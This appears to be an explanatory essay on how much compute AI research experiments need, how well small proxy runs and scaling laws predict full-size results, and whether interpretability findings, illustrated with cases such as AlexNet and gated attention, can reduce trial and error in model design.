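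If experiments mainly reveal what works, a company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would be one way to learn from a leading company. Z.ai does not fit, because the share of compute it uses for final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a firm conclusion.

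### How much compute past inventions needed

Spending totals can't show how much compute a single good idea takes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this for 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the total speed of the chips.

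Many of the inventions were cheap to test. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost $56 at the prices used above. The team's eight chips together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The experiments for AdamW took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculation faster and so can't change the result. Some of these still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads the data structures used to train a model over many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s because testing it requires more than one machine.

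Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount required grew 2.53-fold per year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold per year. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth in compute. Barnett uses a figure of 1.3-fold per year for the improvement in performance per dollar, so spending on compute for each innovation must have nearly doubled every year.

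Frontier training runs grew even faster, by 5-fold per year. If both estimates are right, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrink by about half each year relative to the largest run, or about 30-fold over five years.

Barnett is mainly interested in compute caps, which are proposed legal limits on how much computation a developer may use. He found that about half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

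If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs real training compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need almost ten years to do that much computation. Barnett accepts that caps at this level might slow progress.

### What the published record leaves out

Barnett's figures cover only successful innovations. They are a lower limit on the compute researchers actually used, because the published papers contain little information about the ideas that failed along the way. He points out that the innovations might have required less compute than his figures, since researchers with less compute might have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones earlier.

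Failed ideas are the larger problem for judging whether small tests are enough, because Barnett's catalogue leaves them out. Suppose ten changes look equally good in a small test, but only one still works in a large model. The catalogue would include that one and the cost of its small test, but not the other nine or the large runs in which they failed. The 2021 re-test of transformer changes suggests that a high failure rate is realistic.

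OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside final training runs, enough for more than 3 million tests of 10²¹ FLOP each. It surely ran fewer, since it probably ran much larger tests than those in most of the catalogue's papers and spent some of the money on synthetic data and other work.

Barnett relied on published papers about open models, so he had to leave out the internal inventions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies with the most compute. His catalogue also covers only pretraining. Some questions about post-training are already expensive to test. At $2 per chip-hour, the reinforcement-learning study by Khatri and colleagues would cost more than $800,000.

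The transformer shows why past discoveries made with little compute are a poor guide to future ones. It matched the best translation systems of its day, so its inventors had already tested it at the scale of a practical system. Their largest run used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok 4's used about 20 million times as much.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, although the transformer mattered far more than most and its gain depended on large training runs. A researcher under a strict cap could have invented it but would have gained much less from it. Barnett's result is good evidence that researchers could still develop many ideas under caps, but much weaker evidence of how far those ideas would improve models trained under the same caps.

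### Who can still test what

The table shows how many runs of each size each of three budgets would pay for if spent entirely on runs of that size, assuming chips operate at 40% of maximum speed and cost $2 per hour. The company budgets are R&D compute spending minus the cost of final runs.

| Budget | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s for a year ($140,000) | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
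| MiniMax ($109 million) | 78,000 | 780 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI in 2024 ($4.5 billion) | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 320 | 6 |

A university group with eight H100s can finish a run of 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. It can test components, optimizers and data filters on small models. It can also invent faster ways to do an existing calculation, since their correctness doesn't depend on model size. By Barnett's count, about half of the innovations in the catalogue were within reach of such a machine. Careful tuning is harder, and Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 runs to tune one LSTM. At 10²¹ FLOP each, that many runs would keep eight H100s busy for 15 years. The same machine would need almost six years for the reinforcement-learning study.

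Companies that release open models can test ideas at a much larger scale. MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, can afford hundreds of runs at 10²³ FLOP, large enough to check whether an advantage survives in models with billions of parameters. They also develop their own innovations, as DeepSeek does. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. But these companies can't afford to repeat the largest runs. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, more than twice Z.ai's yearly R&D compute spending and more than three times MiniMax's.

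Only a few laboratories can run many tests at 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train GPT-4, and the gap between them and other developers is growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget. Mertens and colleagues expect developers without access to that much compute to fall behind at the frontier. They also found weak evidence that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, perhaps because repeated experiments are easier at small sizes, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

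Unequal access to compute affects what the rest of the field can learn. A university group can publish a promising result at 10²¹ FLOP, and a frontier laboratory can then try the idea at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the laboratory has little commercial reason to announce the outcome. Publishing a success would give away an advantage, and when a failure goes unpublished, other groups may spend years refining an idea that the laboratory has already ruled out.

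## Can small test runs show what will work at full size?

Even the few laboratories that can afford runs of 10²⁵ FLOP have to make most of their choices using much smaller ones, called proxy runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) compares proxy runs with other cheap substitutes for a full-size experiment. A controlled proxy run can show what a change does only at the size tested, so researchers have to use larger runs to check whether the effect holds at full size.

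### From a small test to a forecast

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new optimizer would improve its next large model. It could find out in five steps:

- Train the old recipe at several small sizes, for example 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP.
- Train the new recipe at the same sizes on the same data, tuning the learning rate for both.
- Fit a scaling law, L = E + a·C^(−α), to each set of results.
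- Extend both curves to the size of the planned run and calculate the compute-equivalent gain there.
- Train both recipes at one or two larger sizes that played no part in the fit, and compare the results with the forecast.

With three learning rates at each size, the small runs for one idea take about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A laboratory could test 100 ideas this way, then retest the best ten at 10²³ FLOP and the best two at 10²⁵, running the old recipe alongside them at every stage. The search would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6% of a run the size of Grok 4's. Nearly all of that compute goes to the three runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, and only about 1% to the small runs. The hard part is choosing the few ideas to test in large runs.

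Some researchers instead keep the model at full size and cut its training short, which can miss problems that appear late in a run. Others give a finished model extra training on the text they want to study, rather than retraining it from scratch. König and colleagues warn that this may measure a different effect. For instance, a model memorises more from repeated passes over a text at the end of training than from one early pass.

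### How accurate the curve has to be

A forecast from 10²¹ FLOP to the 5 × 10²⁶ of Grok 4 covers a 500,000-fold increase in compute. Suppose the fitted curve is right at the largest test run, C_test, but its exponent is wrong by δ. At full size, C, the forecast of reducible loss is then wrong by a factor of (C/C_test)^δ. Converted into compute, the error in the predicted gain is

(C/C_test)^(δ/α)

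Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer. If that is the true value of α and δ is 0.005, the error is a factor of 500,000^(0.005/0.093), or about 2, which is larger than the gain from most single improvements. The laboratory could predict a twofold gain from a change that does nothing, or no gain from a change that would halve the compute needed.

| Largest test run (FLOP) | Exponent wrong by 0.001 | Wrong by 0.005 | Wrong by 0.010 |
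|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.15-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 10²³ | 1.10-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 1.04-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |

The same error barely changes the predicted loss. The transformer's fitted law gives a loss of 2.18 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and raising the exponent by 0.005 changes this to 2.17. A forecast of loss can therefore be very accurate and still not help anyone choose between two recipes.

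Published exponents vary by more than 0.005. Gundlach and colleagues note that another team, using the same tokenizer and slightly different data, found values from 0.092 to 0.106. The Chinchilla study, with a different tokenizer and different data, implies 0.154. Studies that leave out the irreducible loss nearly all report about 0.05, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). A laboratory therefore can't compare its new recipe with a published curve for the old one.

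Some errors also cancel when the laboratory runs both recipes itself. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.9, but the laboratory assumes 1.8 when it fits runs between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP. It then estimates an exponent of 0.086 instead of 0.093, and its forecast of the loss at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 2% too low. But if the new recipe has a true gain of 2 at every size and the laboratory makes the same mistake for both recipes, it still estimates a gain of about 1.8.

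### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A full-size comparison of two recipes is fair only if each uses settings that suit that size, but tuning them through repeated full-size runs is too expensive. Copying settings from a small model often fails. In experiments for *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image network changed about tenfold as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units wide. Using the small network's best rate on the wide one gave very poor results or made training diverge.

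Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. A training step moves the weights in related directions, so the effects add up and their total grows in proportion to n. If each weight moves by the same amount at both widths, the output of a layer 32 times wider changes about 32 times as much.

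Maximal update parametrization (µP) adjusts a network for its width so that a researcher can choose one overall learning rate on a small model and keep it for a large one. With Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on, µP divides the learning rate of the inner and output layers by their width and leaves the input layer's rate unchanged. If a rate of 0.01 suits the inner layers at a width of 256, they get 0.01/32 at 8,192. µP also starts the output layer with smaller random values and rescales the attention scores.

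*Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining. This is good evidence that the settings were usable, but it doesn't show how close they were to the best ones, because finding those would have required tuning the large model directly. Dropout and weight decay don't carry over in the same way, and the method's use on networks with more layers was supported by experiments but not by theory.

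Later work has made µP's advantage less certain. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) constructed some simple problems in which tuning a small model saves compute and others in which it is no better than tuning the large model directly, even with µP.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested µP against a fitted formula. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates and found that

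best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

According to one formula based on small runs, the best learning rate falls to 60% of its old value when a model has ten times as many parameters, and to 45% when it trains on ten times as many tokens. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters were trained on 500 billion tokens, once with this formula and once with µP settings from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. The formula gave better test scores at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the formula and 42.2% with µP. Both methods rely on small runs, so the result isn't evidence against using small runs, but the rule for extrapolating from them evidently matters.

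Newer architectures may also have removed part of the problem that µP solves. The models in this test rescale queries and keys before computing attention. When Zhou and colleagues left that step out, attention scores grew with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had described. Researchers still disagree about which part of µP produces its benefit. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the standard setup matched µP almost completely after one change, to the learning rate of the layer that turns tokens into numbers. But Zhou and colleagues gained almost nothing from tuning that layer separately.

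### Forecasting loss and test scores

The best-known forecast from small runs is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, if outside estimates of GPT-4's total are right). Shortly after the large run began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The actual loss was very close to the forecast, but OpenAI showed the comparison in a chart without stating the size of the error. OpenAI was also forecasting the loss of a single training recipe, which is easier than detecting a small difference between two recipes.

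OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve such problems too rarely to give a usable success rate, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for all but the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On one reasoning task, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline for GPT-4, but its accuracy rose.

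The OLMo project, which publishes its models, data and code, has tested a method that needs less compute, and has done so more openly. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on one, two, five and ten times the Chinchilla amount of text. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

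The forecast first uses one curve to predict, from model size and training data, how much probability a model will give to the correct answers on a test. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert this into the share of questions the model gets right. Predicting the share directly gave an average error of more than 30 percentage points. The two-stage forecast was off by about 4 points on average across eight tests, and by no more than 2 points on four of them, including MMLU. As a percentage of the true score, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.7% on MMLU to 17.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

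Part of this error depended on which loss the forecast was based on, a choice the researchers would have had to make in advance. Using loss over general web text instead of over the test's own answers cut the ARC-Challenge error for the smaller target from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the MMLU error for the larger target from 0.7% to 5.0%. Bhagia and colleagues also found that if a small model's loss on a test fluctuated a lot near the end of training, the forecast for that test tended to be poor (a correlation of 0.82). A laboratory can check for such fluctuation before it pays for the large run.

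The format of a test also matters, because models below several billion parameters do little better than guessing when they must choose an answer by its letter. Their scores therefore show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. The ladder avoids this problem by comparing the probability a model assigns to each complete answer.

A forecast from small models can miss the large models' scores and still support the right choice between two options, if it misses by the same amount for both. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore separates prediction error from decision accuracy, which measures how often small models rank two options in the same order as large models do. A laboratory choosing between datasets or architectures needs small runs with high decision accuracy.

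### Forecasting from models that already exist

It is also possible to fit scaling laws without training anything. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard test scores for 77 openly released models from 21 families, such as Llama 2. They found that three underlying measures of ability could account for about 97% of the variation in the scores. Within a family, the main measure S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

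S = θ·log(C) + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The researchers assume that ability relates to performance on a harder task in the same way for every family, so they can fit one curve to all the models.

The researchers fitted their curves to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used the curves to forecast the performance of the other 30. Some tasks, such as unscrambling words, had seemed to become possible suddenly at a certain size. With this many models, performance on these tasks followed a steep but smooth curve, and the researchers could often forecast the rise from models that did only slightly better than guessing. In a stronger test than most scaling laws have passed, they published their fitted curves in advance in May 2024, and the forecasts held up well on 20 models collected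 by that September, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

Ruan and colleagues' method can also forecast whether a technique applied after pretraining will help stronger models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped more as general ability rose. But the method can't evaluate an untried architecture, because a new family's θ and ν are unknown until someone trains some of its models. Ruan and colleagues accept that choosing pretraining settings still requires training runs. Comparing existing families doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because they also differ in data.

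### Where small runs have misled

Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text is the best-documented example of a result that held in small runs but failed at larger sizes. It wasted almost no compute in the small runs. Besides the learning-rate schedule, later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues attribute the failure to parameters left out of the count and a warm-up period that stayed the same length at every size.

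Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 at the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They also offer evidence that developers followed the original rule. GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on only 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to the rule's ratio and far below Chinchilla's 20.

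Rankings can also reverse. Among the five architectures from Tay and colleagues' experiment in the earlier table, nine of the ten pairs keep the same order between the smallest size and the one called "large", a decision accuracy of 90%. But four of those nine pairs include the Performer, which is clearly the worst at both sizes, and a laboratory rarely needs help to reject an obvious failure. The pair that reverses, the Evolved Transformer and the ordinary transformer, has the closest losses of any pair at the smallest size. Small runs are least reliable for such close comparisons.

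Forecasts can also fail when a laboratory changes something else in the training setup. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws for model size and data held only while the mixture of training text stayed the same. Another study found that small models no longer reliably showed which data was best once other training settings changed. A laboratory that tests an optimizer and a data filter separately therefore can't assume that both forecasts will hold when it uses the two methods together.

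Large runs sometimes become unstable with settings that worked well in small ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced two known instabilities in small models by training them at high learning rates. In one, the scores inside attention grow too large, and in the other, the scores from which the model calculates its output probabilities drift. The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in the small ones. In two cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it occurred by tracking how the size of the network's internal values and gradients changed with scale.

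This makes it possible to check a new recipe for known weaknesses on a small budget, but it gives less protection against an instability that nobody has seen before. A short run may also end before problems appear, since Zhou and colleagues found that their models' internal values changed more with additional training text than with additional parameters.

### What a search by small runs throws away

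These errors involve ideas that are tested at a larger size. Small runs also determine which ideas get that far, so they favour changes that already help small models.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan in 2024, is an extreme case of small-scale testing. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes to under 3 in about a year. Everyone has the same target, data and hardware, and others can rerun each entry, so the comparisons are unusually clean. The Muon optimizer became widely known through this contest and later proved useful in larger models. But the original model had only 124 million parameters, about the size at which Muon's lead over AdamW was greatest in Wen and colleagues' tests. Some entries also save time through code written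 for one type of chip, and compute-equivalent gain would not include those savings.

The table uses three imaginary ideas to show how a search of this kind could go wrong. Each figure is the compute-equivalent gain over the old recipe, whose exponent is 0.093.

| Compute of the old-recipe run (FLOP) | Steady idea | Fading idea | Growing idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
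| 10²³ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

A laboratory that ranks ideas by their results at 10²¹ FLOP would choose the fading idea, which makes the full-size run worse, and reject the growing one, which would cut that run's compute to a third. Yet the exponents are close, at 0.089 for the fading idea and 0.103 for the growing one, so the differences that decide the outcome are about as large as the errors considered earlier.

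Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods reduce performance in small runs but improve it in large ones. They conclude that a limit on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful. There is no good estimate of how many exist. A laboratory finds out when an idea that did well in small runs fails at full size, but when it wrongly rejects an idea after small runs, it never does the full-size run that would reveal the mistake. Its own experience will therefore make small tests look more reliable than they are.

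Ranking ideas by their trend as well as their latest result would reduce this bias. The growing idea's gain doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 within the small runs, and careful repeated tests could detect that. In the search described at the start, the laboratory could reserve two of its ten places at 10²³ FLOP for ideas that are behind but catching up, at no extra cost. By that size, the growing idea would have caught up with the other two.

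## Can understanding a model's internals replace trial and error?

A small run can show that one recipe beats another without showing why. A laboratory that knew the reason could better judge whether the advantage would last at full size, and might need fewer runs to find the better recipe. Interpretability researchers try to find such reasons by studying what a trained network computes internally and how.

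### The case for deliberate design

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before co-founding Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this approach. In 2019 another researcher published an account of his views, which Olah described as accurate. Olah complained that researchers improve models by trying one technique after another on standard tests and keeping whatever works. He wanted them to find out why a model works and use that knowledge to design the next one. He also thought such work would suit researchers who can't afford large training runs.

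Olah's main argument is that inspecting a trained model could teach a researcher orders of magnitude more than the usual result of an experiment, which is only whether the loss went up or down. He put that result at one or two bits of information. His example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. A designer who wanted the network to handle curved surfaces better could add neurons there.

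Olah had doubts about his own example. His team had studied the network for a long time to reach a "maybe", while someone else had added layers, tried a dozen other changes without any such study, and got much better results. He expected such untargeted tweaking and automated architecture search to be very hard to beat.

His estimate of one or two bits is about right. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a change has probability p of helping, finding out whether it helped provides this many bits:

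H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

In the 2021 re-test of transformer changes, 15 of 51 versions beat the baseline, so learning whether a version did so gave 0.87 bits of information on average. If only one change in ten helps, that falls to 0.47 bits. Measuring the size of the effect gives more information. Suppose the true effects of changes on a test score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and retraining adds random variation of 0.2 points, the level the Tencent team measured. The score then gives ½·log₂(1 + 1²/0.2²), or about 2.4 bits.

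Inspection can provide far more bits than that, since a trained network contains billions of numbers. But most of those numbers don't help a designer tell which design is better.

Even a little relevant information would be valuable. Suppose one of 1,000 possible changes works. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. If inspection provides 3.3 bits of information, enough to narrow the search to 100 changes that include the one that works, the average falls to about 50. This saves $630,000 if each test uses 10²¹ FLOP and costs $1,400, and $63 million if each test uses 10²³ FLOP. A correct hint therefore saves more money as tests become more expensive.

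### Two kinds of understanding

Steven Byrnes, replying to Olah's argument, distinguished between understanding a trained model and understanding why its design works. Someone could trace how a particular network recognises a dog without knowing why its architecture, learning method and settings suit the task. Byrnes thought that understanding trained models would mainly make AI safer, while understanding designs would mainly make it more capable. He also expected researchers to try to understand designs without encouragement, and to outcompete those who relied on automated search.

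Researchers derived the learning-rate rule µP mathematically, without needing to know what any neuron detects. Such successes suggest that theory can reduce the number of training runs, but they aren't evidence that inspecting trained models would do the same.

Olah replied that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to understanding designs, because it gives richer feedback on each experiment. He had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted it to suggest specific steps for improving their models.

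### The argument from cost

Rising training costs seem to strengthen Olah's case, but only if four claims are true:

- Trials are becoming more expensive.
- Inspecting a model provides more useful information than spending the same money on further trials.
- Researchers can turn that information into design changes.
- Cheaper methods, such as proxy runs, don't find the same changes first.

Full-size trials are becoming more expensive, but small ones are becoming cheaper. Rising costs are therefore a reason to inspect a model's internals instead of running trials only when small tests can't answer the question.

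For those questions, inspection is cheaper, because a laboratory that has already trained a full-size model can study it without paying to train another. Running text through a finished model takes a third of the compute of training on the same text, so running the model over 1% of its training text takes about 0.3% of the training compute. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that would be a little over $2 million at the prices used earlier, compared with $700 million for a new run.

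Human effort is the greater obstacle. *Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay from about 2021, describes how researchers in Olah's tradition collect the inputs that excite each neuron most strongly, look for groups of closely connected neurons, guess what each group computes, and test the guess. In InceptionV1, for instance, one neuron responds to black-and-white images. Strong negative connections link it to neurons that respond to bright colours, so the network seems to detect black and white by the absence of colour.

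Collecting examples for every neuron becomes harder as the network and its dataset grow, and researchers searched for the connected groups of neurons by hand. The essay suggests finding the large groups first and labelling only the neurons in the most active ones, but this could miss the combined effect of many weak connections. Labels are also partly subjective. A neuron that seems to detect car windows may be responding to something that tends to appear with them.

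The black-and-white detector also casts doubt on the third claim. The account of this part of the network is clear and plausible, but it doesn't suggest any change to the design. Even when inspection exposes a fault, someone has to train a new model to find out whether the fix works. Inspection could reduce the number of trials but not eliminate them.

Understanding a model's internals doesn't fully remove the need for a large budget. Small groups can study models that others have trained, but they usually don't have access to the internals of the largest ones.

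### Redesigning AlexNet's first layers

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is the clearest example of inspection leading to a better design, and one of the oldest. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that without an understanding of how convolutional networks work, people could improve them only by trial and error. They examined AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier.

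A convolutional network such as AlexNet detects patterns with filters. To see what a filter in a later layer had responded to, Zeiler and Fergus kept one of the layer's responses, set all the others to zero, and worked backwards through the network to the pixels. Some steps in the network keep only the largest number in each small region, so the researchers recorded where each of those numbers had come from and put it back in the same place. This produced a picture of the pattern that had triggered the response.

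The pictures revealed two faults. The first layer's filters detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer's pictures contained false patterns because the first layer's filters moved across the image in steps of 4 pixels, which sampled it too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and the steps from 4 pixels to 2.

Their copy of AlexNet left the correct category out of its top five guesses for 18.1% of images, and the revised network did so for 16.5%. AlexNet's inventors had to average the outputs of five networks to get a similar improvement, from 18.2% to 16.4%.

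The two changes may not account for all of the improvement. Zeiler and Fergus also restored connections in the middle layers that AlexNet had omitted to split the network across two chips, and they didn't report the effect of each change separately. The smaller steps also quadruple the number of filter positions, so although each filter covers 49 pixels instead of 121, the first layer needs about 1.6 times as many operations. Simply enlarging three middle layers reduced the error further, to 16.0%.

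Even so, Zeiler and Fergus inspected the model before changing it, and the inspection showed them which settings to change. At the time, one training run took only about 12 days on a single graphics chip, so they could test the changes directly on a full-size model.

### Checkerboard patterns in generated images

Olah's best candidate for a success was an article he had co-written, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), about why images made by neural networks often contain a faint checkerboard pattern.

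Many image generators start with a small, rough image and enlarge it in stages, usually by a method called deconvolution. Each point in the small image contributes to a square of pixels in the larger one. If the squares are 3 pixels wide and start 2 pixels apart, neighbouring squares along a row overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel lies in two squares and the rest in one. The same happens down each column, so some pixels get contributions from four squares and others from only one.

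A network could learn to compensate for the uneven overlap, but it rarely does so completely. Making the width of the squares a multiple of the spacing removes the uneven overlap, but networks built that way often still learned similar patterns. When Odena and colleagues instead enlarged the image by copying pixels and then applied an ordinary convolution, the checkerboards disappeared in two quite different kinds of image generator.

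They reported no gain on a standard test. Olah later said this success was striking more because it made models do what their designers intended than because it improved a benchmark.

It is also only loosely a case of interpretability because, in Byrnes's terms, the researchers understood a design rather than a trained model. They looked at finished images and worked through the arithmetic of one operation, but did not study what any neuron had learned.

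The case does show how understanding can save training runs. The checkerboards appear even in a generator whose parameters are still random, so a designer can find the fault and test a fix without training anything. Odena and colleagues remarked that researchers might learn a lot about generator design this way, since training is slow. Trial and error still had a role. They had trouble with a smoother way of enlarging the image, and suspected this was because they had kept settings tuned for deconvolution.

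### Induction heads and the H3 and Hyena designs

The most discussed case in language models began with Anthropic's research on induction heads. A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each called a head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a passage has already mentioned "Harry Potter", such a head helps the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again.

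H3's designers wanted their language model, from December 2022, to replace most attention with an operation that needs less computation and carries a running memory. They credited the work on induction heads as an inspiration and built a small test of the skill those heads perform, in which a model has to recall what followed a given symbol earlier in a sequence. Existing running-memory designs did badly on it, so the designers added parts that store recent tokens and compare them with later ones. Hyena, a successor to H3, drew on the same research.

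The main benefit is that computation grows more slowly with the length of a passage. Attention's computation grows as n², where n is the number of tokens, while H3's grows as n·log(n). Going from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens multiplies attention's computation by 64 and H3's by about 10. The Hyena paper reported that its model matched a transformer with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25.

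Inspection came before the change here too, but it helped less directly than in the AlexNet case. It showed something that transformers do well and that any replacement would also need to do, but not how to build the replacement. Researchers could also have written the same recall test just by watching how transformers behave.

### Attention sinks and gated attention

In a more recent and better-measured case, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite order. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, they first added a gate to attention and then looked inside the models to find out why it helped.

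A head's attention scores must add up to 1 across the tokens it can attend to. When none of those tokens is relevant, the attention still has to go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. In the ordinary model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

The gate multiplies a head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

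Y′ = Y × sigmoid(X·W)

X is the list of numbers for the current token, and W is a table of parameters learned in training. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If nothing in the passage is relevant to the current token, the gate can reduce the head's output nearly to zero.

Qiu and colleagues found the best version by comparing about 30 variants. The variants differed in which of five positions the gate occupied, whether the heads shared a gate or had their own, whether the gate multiplied or added, and which of two functions it used. They trained their main models, which had 15 billion parameters and used 2.54 billion of them for each token, on 400 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one such run takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and would cost about $8,500 at the prices used earlier, so thirty runs would cost roughly $250,000.

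The table shows some of the results. Lower perplexity is better.

| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gates on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| The same, but all heads share one gate | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values, before attention blends them | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| Gate that is the same for every token | 5.917 | 36.4% |

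The best gate also raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because using as many for additional attention heads reduced perplexity only to 5.953.

The gate's benefit at fixed settings looks modest when measured in compute. It lowered the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 7.499 to 7.404 after 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion. Interpolating between the two results without the gate suggests that adding it helped about as much as training on 10–15% more text. Its effect on stability may matter more. In one deeper model, training at a high learning rate diverged without the gate but succeeded with it, and the result was better than the ungated model had reached at a lower rate.

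Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that attention normally applies two linear steps in a row, which are no more expressive than one, and a gate between them removes that limit. The second is that the gate filters out information the current token doesn't need. In further runs to test these explanations, a gate placed after both linear steps hardly helped, as the first predicts. A gate that couldn't go below 0.5, and so couldn't filter much out, gave only about half the improvement.

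The model that kept half of the improvement still had its attention sink. With a gate shared by all heads, a model got about 85% of the improvement while 30% of its attention still went to the first token. Removing the sink can therefore account for only part of the gain in perplexity.

Inspecting the model did lead to one further discovery. Because the sink had gone, the researchers tested whether the gated model would adapt better than the ordinary one after they extended both to much longer passages. On passages of 128,000 tokens, four times the length used in the last stage of training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a standard test and the ordinary one 31.7. Before the extension, the two had scored almost equally within the training range. The extension cut the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens from 79.5 to 37.9, but the gated model's only from 79.8 to 72.9. Qiu and colleagues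 acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why removing the sink would help with longer passages.

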